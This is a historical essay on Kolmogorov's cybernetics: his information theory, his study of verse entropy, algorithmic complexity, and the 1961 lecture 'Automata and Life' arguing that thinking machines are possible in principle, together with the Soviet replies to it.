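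Kolmogorov was also interested in circuits. On 27 November 1951 he spoke to the Moscow Mathematical Society about using logic to design networks of relays, which are electrically operated switches. Two switches in a row let current through only if both are closed, like a logical "and", while two side by side let it through if either is closed, like "or". Uspensky believes that no one in the country had spoken on this topic to such a broad mathematical audience before.

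### Information in speech and verse

The American mathematician Claude Shannon had published his theory of communication in 1948. He measured the information in a message by how much uncertainty it removes. The result of one toss of a fair coin carries one bit, and a choice among eight equally likely letters carries three, because three yes-or-no questions settle it. When the possibilities are not equally likely, each one with probability p contributes p × log₂(1/p) to the average information, which Shannon called entropy. A toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten carries only about 0.47 bits on average, because the result is usually no surprise.

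Soviet readers first met Shannon's theory in an incomplete translation. In 1953 its editor, Nikolai Zheleznov, retitled Shannon's article "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and cut parts of it, probably because he thought them idealistic. Uspensky believes, though he is not certain, that Kolmogorov worked from this version, reached several ideas on his own, and later learned that they were in the passages Zheleznov had cut. One of these passages was a section on using the frequencies of letters and words to produce text that looks increasingly like English.

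Kolmogorov later studied the same kind of question in Russian. If all 32 letters of a simplified alphabet were equally likely, each would carry five bits. Letters in real text carry much less, because earlier letters limit what can come next. Shannon had estimated the figure for English by asking people to guess the next letter, and Kolmogorov ran similar experiments in Russian in which the guessers could also say how sure they were. Another method, estimating how many grammatical texts the words in a standard dictionary allow, gave about 1.9 bits per letter. The guessing experiments on literary texts gave lower values, as expected, because meaning and style rule out many sentences that grammar permits.

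To study verse, Kolmogorov divided the entropy of language into its capacity to convey different meanings and its flexibility in expressing the same meaning in different words. Metre and rhyme use up some of this flexibility. If they require more than the language has, a poet can no longer express a chosen thought in the chosen form. Kolmogorov also calculated how often each rhythm would occur in a given metre if words fell into it by chance, and compared these frequencies with those in actual poems. The differences point to a poet's own preferences, conscious or not.

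He regarded these studies as part of cybernetics. In a lecture on 19 October 1960 he asked why composing verse should be a worse example of higher nervous activity than salivation, the subject of Pavlov's experiments on dogs. But he didn't want linguists to expect too much from mathematics. In 1966 he told an audience that mathematicians themselves do not speak a formalised language, and that the informality of ordinary language is an advantage.

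### The encyclopedia article

Kolmogorov's encyclopedia article grew out of an argument with his three assistants. In January 1957, Uspensky, Ivanov and Polivanov gave him eight theses in which they treated information as a basic concept that needs no definition and cybernetics as the science of organised systems. He criticised the theses the same day and sent back eight of his own, dated 20 January. He replied that information can be defined and that a science of all organised systems would be too broad to have a common programme of work.

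His definition starts from what information does. Information may be a message about some state of affairs, like a thermometer reading, or an order that determines an action, like the signal that turns on a boiler. Two messages carry the same information if they give the same probability to every possible state of affairs, so a light and a bell triggered by exactly the same conditions carry the same information. Kolmogorov thought Shannon had largely solved the problem of measuring information, but he kept the measure out of the definition of cybernetics, just as nobody defines physics by the quantity of energy.

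In a draft of 24 January, Kolmogorov included in cybernetics an automatic machine tool that reads a drawing with a photocell and calculates how to cut a complicated part. He left the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning weights close a valve when the engine runs too fast, to ordinary mechanics because the message needs hardly any processing.

Kolmogorov's article "Cybernetics" came out in 1958 in volume 51, a supplement to the encyclopedia's second edition. The editors needed the supplement partly because the fifty main volumes had omitted entries such as "Wiener", "information" and "cybernetics". Kolmogorov also wrote the entry on information, and he told Uspensky that its title alone had worried certain government agencies and delayed the volume. In "Cybernetics" he defined the subject as the study of how machines, living organisms and combinations of them receive, store, process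 and use information.

He also argued that it is better to store information in discrete form, as separate states, than in continuous form, which varies smoothly. He had told Uspensky in December 1956 that this preference was the really new idea in cybernetics, since people had long known that different organised systems could be studied together. The advantage is clearest in copying. A gramophone record stores sound in a continuous groove, and each copy adds small errors that become part of the recording. In a handwritten text, a slightly crooked letter A is still recognisable as an A, so the next copyist can write it correctly.

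Kolmogorov's strongest claim was that machines can take over any strictly bounded and formally described area of thought. Chess meets both conditions because its rules specify every position and every legal move, but nobody had given such a description of how a reader recognises a good poem. Even a complete description doesn't guarantee a method that always gives an answer. In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church had proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it follows from given axioms. A machine can follow any exact procedure a person can, but neither has a general procedure for this problem.

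At the end of the article he wrote that machines only serve goals that people have set for them. This was close to the 1957 draft, which had left the goals of conscious human activity outside cybernetics. It may have been his settled view at the time, or just what suited an official encyclopedia. Three years later, in his lecture "Automata and Life" of 6 April 1961, he treated the question as open.

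### The shortest program

Kolmogorov's best-known contribution to information theory came after that lecture. In February 1962 he sailed for Calcutta because ear trouble kept him from flying. At the Indian Statistical Institute there, he wrote "On Tables of Random Numbers", published in 1963, in which he returned to von Mises's frequencies without requiring an infinite series of trials. He treated a finite table as random if the share of ones stayed nearly the same in every sufficiently long selection made by a limited set of simple rules.

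In 1965, four years after "Automata and Life", he defined complexity more generally. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that makes a computer print it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because the program needs only an instruction to print a zero and the number of repetitions, which takes 20 binary digits to write. The results of a million coin tosses, written as ones and zeros, almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the full list.

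A count proves this. There are 2 to the power 1,000,000 strings of a million binary digits, but fewer than 2 to the power 999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 digits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 digits.

Shannon's measure can't separate the two cases in this way, because it applies to a source of messages with known probabilities. If a fair coin produces the digits, a million zeros are as probable as any other particular string. Complexity describes the individual string, whatever produced it. The first million digits of π look irregular, but their complexity is low because a short program can calculate them.

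Kolmogorov showed that the definition depends only to a limited extent on the programming language, because a suitable general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program. The length of that program does not depend on the string, so it makes little difference for long strings, though it can matter a great deal for short ones. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff had published essentially the same idea in 1964, and Kolmogorov acknowledged his priority when he learned of it. Gregory Chaitin, also in the United States, reached it independently soon afterwards.

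No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every string. If one existed, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million digits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million digits, contradicting the string's complexity. One can show that a string is simple by finding a short program for it, but no general method can show that a shorter one does not exist.

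## What did he say about thinking machines in 1961, and how was it received?

Kolmogorov prepared "Automata and Life" for a seminar of staff and postgraduates in the mechanics and mathematics faculty of Moscow State University and circulated written theses beforehand. So many other people were interested that the talk on 6 April 1961 became a public lecture.

Most readers know what Kolmogorov said from a popular account by N. G. Rychkova, who worked in his laboratory. The magazine *Tekhnika — molodezhi* ("Technology for Youth") printed it in October and November 1961. Kolmogorov's preface, dated 25 August and reprinted in the 1998 collection, set out five theses of his own. He called Rychkova's account correct in all essentials, but added that some of the wording, and so some shades of meaning, were hers. The theses are therefore the safest guide to what he was ready to defend, while most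 of the examples and detailed arguments come from her account.

The difference affects the best-known phrase, "Materialism is wonderful!" In *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* ("On the Discussion of the Prospects of Cybernetics"), Tondl (1963) treats it as Kolmogorov's own slogan, but according to the preface, the magazine's editors had made it a subheading.

### The argument

Kolmogorov began with Friedrich Engels's definition of life as a special form of existence of protein bodies. Engels's writings had official authority in the Soviet Union, and Kolmogorov called the definition progressive and correct for life on Earth. But he argued that space travel had made it possible to meet beings that have the important properties of living and even thinking creatures but are built differently. (Yuri Gagarin went into orbit six days after the lecture.) A definition that mentions protein would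 exclude such beings in advance. In Rychkova's account, he teased the novelist Ivan Yefremov, who thought that every highly organised being would have two eyes and a nose. Kolmogorov asked why one shouldn't look like a thin film of mould spread over rocks.

His second thesis was that electronic machines can model life and thought, and that their discrete character is no serious obstacle. A system with a very large number of elements may have properties that none of them has, even if each only does arithmetic. No single relay can play chess, for example, but machines built from many simple parts already played it, though not well.

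Some people objected that living things move continuously, not in steps. A slalom skier follows a smooth curve, and nobody calculates it by formal logic. Kolmogorov thought that a discrete mechanism in the brain most likely produces even this feeling for a continuous line. Others pointed out that chance affects how nerve cells behave. He replied that engineers can build chance into an automaton too, although a prepared tape of random numbers stops being random if the machine uses it too often. He concluded that living organisms combine discrete and continuous mechanisms, some of them governed by chance, but that the discrete ones play the main role in processing information.

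In the third thesis, which contains his main conclusion, Kolmogorov wrote that if we define "alive" and "thinking" purely by what a system does, we must admit that people can in principle create living and thinking beings artificially. Under such a definition, we might, for instance, count as thinking any material system with which one can sensibly discuss problems of modern science or literature.

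This conclusion depends on the "if", and anyone who defines thought as the work of living nerve cells can reject it. According to Rychkova's account, Kolmogorov preferred a functional definition because we can't observe another being's inner life directly and have to judge it from behaviour. Without an objective way to do this, he thought, we have no answer to a solipsist, who believes that only his own mind exists. He admitted that science did not yet have exact definitions of will, thought and emotion, but he expected it to find them.

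To show how hard this would be, he imagined an observer who studies people as we study an anthill, with no sympathy for them. The observer could work out what a railway timetable is for, because a person who loses one misses the train. A concert would be much harder to explain. A crowd gathers in the evening, a few people climb onto a platform and make disorderly movements, the others sit still, and then everyone leaves without discussion.

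Kolmogorov thought Alan Turing's question of whether a machine could be indistinguishable from a person was elegant but missed the main point. He was less interested in copying known human abilities than in whether people could create new life that was as highly organised as ours but perhaps quite unlike it.

### Questions no machine can answer

Opponents of thinking machines often appealed to the theory of algorithms. Any sufficiently rich formal system allows questions that look meaningful but nobody can settle by its rules. Some people inferred that a machine can only develop the system and that it takes a human to find the right answer.

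Kolmogorov replied that this argument depends on an idealised picture of thinking, in which a person can answer every question correctly and a brain can carry out calculations of unlimited length. Since no one can do this, he said, people can't think by that standard either. He joked that to meet it, humanity would have to settle among the stars, spread its calculations through infinite space and leave them to its descendants to continue.

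Tondl agreed that neither people nor machines can solve problems that have no algorithm. He added that a person may still make progress by trial and error or by successive approximations, but that a machine can imitate these methods too. The reply is good, but it only removes an objection and doesn't show that a machine can do everything a person can.

### How much is "very much"?

Another doubt was that the human cortex has about ten billion nerve cells, and a machine with that many parts seemed out of reach. Kolmogorov answered that conscious thought handles surprisingly little information. He said a slalom skier takes in and processes much more in ten seconds than a mathematician does in forty seconds of intense work. A model of conscious thought might therefore need far fewer elements than a model of the whole brain. This is a guess, because a short chain of conscious ideas may depend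 on a lot of unconscious work.

He also sorted numbers by what people can do with them in practice. A number is small if someone can go through all the on-off functions with that many inputs. For example, three two-position switches controlling a lamp have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings. A function assigns on or off to each setting, so there are 2 to the power 8, or 256, functions. A patient person could write them all down, so three is a small number.

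Five switches have 32 settings and 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible functions. Writing them all out at one per second would take about 136 years, so five, unlike three, is not a small number for a person.

Kolmogorov called a number of objects medium if a person can go through them one by one but can't go through all their combinations. He put this at about a thousand. A number is large if a person can't go through all the objects but can still give each one a label. His figure for this was 10 to the power 100, the number of strings of a hundred decimal digits. A person can write down any one of these strings but couldn't list them all. The limits for machines are higher.

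Kolmogorov distinguished "too many to search" from "infinite". He believed that life and thought involve very large numbers but don't require infinity. A machine doesn't need infinite power to model them, but it can't succeed by trying every possibility. He advised cyberneticians to look first for problems they could solve without such a search.

### What he warned against

In his fourth thesis, Kolmogorov wrote that the real successes of cybernetics were much more modest than popular books and articles suggested. His main example was machine music. In one American method he described, the machine stores about 70 cowboy songs or hymns. It takes four notes, finds every song that contains them in the same order, picks one at random and copies the note that follows them. Then it repeats the search with the last four notes of the new tune.

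If the last four notes count as the present state, this is a random process of the kind he had studied in 1931. He explained that it can't do what its admirers hoped. A machine that matches seven notes instead of four will almost never find two songs that share them, so it copies one song to the end. If it matches only two, so many songs fit that the result is noise. Yet he had seen serious claims that a longer match produces classical music and a shorter one jazz. He exempted the Soviet researcher Rudolf Zaripov from this criticism.

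His deeper objection was that no one could yet explain objectively how beings that want music differ from beings that don't. Until someone could, a composing machine would model only the outward features of music. He was just as impatient with a speaker at the Moscow House of Writers who argued that engineering colleges should take over medical training because differential equations describe cycles in the body. Kolmogorov said that specialists in automatic control might well help, but they would first have to learn medicine.

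Kolmogorov thought cybernetics had studied only two extremes of mental life, conditioned reflexes and formal logic, and had hardly touched what lies between them. Mathematicians often start with a vague idea and some rough sketches of figures and formulas, and he hoped a machine working in this gap might one day turn these into finished form. He said nobody yet knew how to build such a machine.

The fifth thesis concerns human dignity. In Rychkova's account, he said that many people dislike the idea that a person is a material system of finite complexity, which someone might encode and send by telegraph. He saw nothing degrading in this idea, and held that understanding how people create things does not reduce the value or beauty of what they create. He wanted people to replace their "senseless" fear of imitation with satisfaction that humans, who had recently found arithmetic lofty and mysterious,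 could build such things.

Kolmogorov did not warn that artificial beings might be dangerous. The only machine he mentioned that wants to govern humanity comes from a story by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, which Kolmogorov called interesting and witty. Wiener, by contrast, liked to tell the legend of the golem, a clay servant that flooded its master's rooms after he forgot to stop it.

### The letter to Berg

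The lecture caused trouble before the magazine printed any of it. Axel Berg, an admiral and radio engineer who headed the Academy's council on cybernetics, sent Kolmogorov an inquiry. Kolmogorov's reply survives, but the inquiry is apparently lost.

Kolmogorov copied out the five theses and wrote that he expected them to cause great arguments. He defended Rychkova, saying that his own theses had caused the unease, not faults in her account. He thought the magazine's editors had made some details rather vulgar, but that there was nothing criminal in the text. He intended to defend the theses in a more serious publication, which would take time. The editors had agreed to listen if Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, found it quite impermissible to print the popular account first. Kolmogorov added that he wouldn't understand the reasons for such an objection, since the ideas were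 not new and many Soviet colleagues shared them.

The account came out that autumn, so Keldysh evidently did not stop it. Kolmogorov sent a copy of the letter to Aleksei Lyapunov, Berg's deputy. In an accompanying note, he doubted whether it had been wise to include the fourth thesis, about exaggerated successes, in a reply to Berg. He had really been writing for an internal discussion among fellow cyberneticians. An official who wanted to restrain cybernetics could have used such criticism from its most famous supporter against it.

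An outline for a book or long article on the foundations of cybernetics was later found among his papers. It starts with stable systems such as crystals and storms, goes on to growth, reproduction and control, and ends with artificial living beings.

### The replies

Berg protected cybernetics but did not accept the third thesis. In 1962 he wrote that machines "do not think and never will", because only the living nerve cells of a human brain can think. According to the commentary on the letter, a collection called *The Possible and the Impossible in Cybernetics* opened with Kolmogorov's theses and closed with an article by Berg. The two men disagreed partly about the definition of thinking, since Berg included the material in it and Kolmogorov's conclusion depended on leaving the material out.

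Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky, specialists in the theory of machines, took a different view, according to Tondl's summary. They accepted that automata would solve more and more intellectual problems, but said that automata would do so in their own way, which would grow less like human thinking. Tondl compared this with aircraft, since early aeroplanes looked more like birds than jets do. This is a fair point about imitation, but it hardly counts against Kolmogorov, who expected artificial beings to be unlike people.

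Tondl's criticism of Turing is that someone may be convinced a machine thinks when it does not. This is more awkward for Kolmogorov, because his test also relies on a person to judge whether a discussion is sensible.

The longest reply came from Ernst Kolman, who had helped to make cybernetics respectable in 1955. It appears next to Kolmogorov's lecture in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kolman and Pekelis, 1968), a collection Kolman co-edited. Kolman argued that machines are products of human labour while people are products of natural evolution, and that living matter has its own laws. He thought that stretching a definition proves nothing, since the same method could show that dogs and chairs are alike because both have four legs. He also called it baseless to attribute thoughts and feelings to beings completely unlike us.

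Kolman agreed, however, that Engels's definition was too narrow and that life should be defined by its functions, though he insisted that a machine that models these functions is still not alive. He also conceded that science might one day describe emotions and will formally, which would remove any fundamental obstacle to reproducing them in machines, and asked only that people treat this as a hypothesis.

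### Did Kolmogorov change his mind?

Kolman also quoted Kolmogorov against himself. Kolmogorov had written at the end of his 1958 encyclopedia article that machines only serve goals that people set. Kolman said this was still true, since even a program that writes other programs or forms hypotheses does so only because someone programmed it to.

The quotation is accurate, and Kolmogorov had gone further than it suggests. In 1958 he called this a difference of principle between machines and human thought. In his 1959 preface to the Russian edition of W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he wrote that the purposeful work of machines has no independence and is merely a technical appendage to human activity. The 1998 collection reprints both texts.

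By 1961 Kolmogorov was asking whether machines could set themselves tasks that their designers had not given them, and he saw no limits in principle to the cybernetic study of life and consciousness. He objected to defining cybernetics as the study of systems whose goals are fixed in advance, and said it should explain how ordinary causes produce systems that act purposefully. Heredity serves to preserve and improve a species, but nobody outside the living system gave it that purpose. If goals can arise this way in organisms, it is hard to see why they could never arise in machines that reproduce and evolve.

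He probably changed his mind, from treating human goals as a boundary to treating the origin of goals as a scientific problem, though he did not claim that any existing machine had goals of its own. The statements would be consistent if in 1958 he meant only machines as engineers then built them, but the words "difference of principle" make this reading difficult. Official caution could also explain the 1958 wording, but his unpublished draft of 1957 took the same position.

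### Later statements

Kolmogorov returned to the subject in the press. The weekly *Nedelya* published his "Artificial Intelligent Beings Are Possible" in 1962, and *Komsomolskaya Pravda* published his "Portrait of a Thinking Automaton" in June 1969. The 1962 title suggests that the criticism had not made him back down, although newspaper editors often choose headlines.

In 1983 he sounded less excited about technology in general. He told Marutyan that the astronomer Iosif Shklovsky was probably right that a civilisation that escapes catastrophe eventually loses interest in technology. Kolmogorov imagined a return to a simpler, childlike joy in life. This is consistent with the lecture, since people could lose interest in building thinking machines even if such machines are possible.

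The chatbots of 2026 think by the test in Kolmogorov's third thesis, because one can sensibly discuss both science and literature with them. His complaint about machine music could still be used against the test, since a good conversation is also an outward sign. He also hoped for a machine that would assist mathematicians by finishing the work after they supplied the idea. This hope has come true in a form he did not describe, as AI systems now find proofs of open problems themselves.
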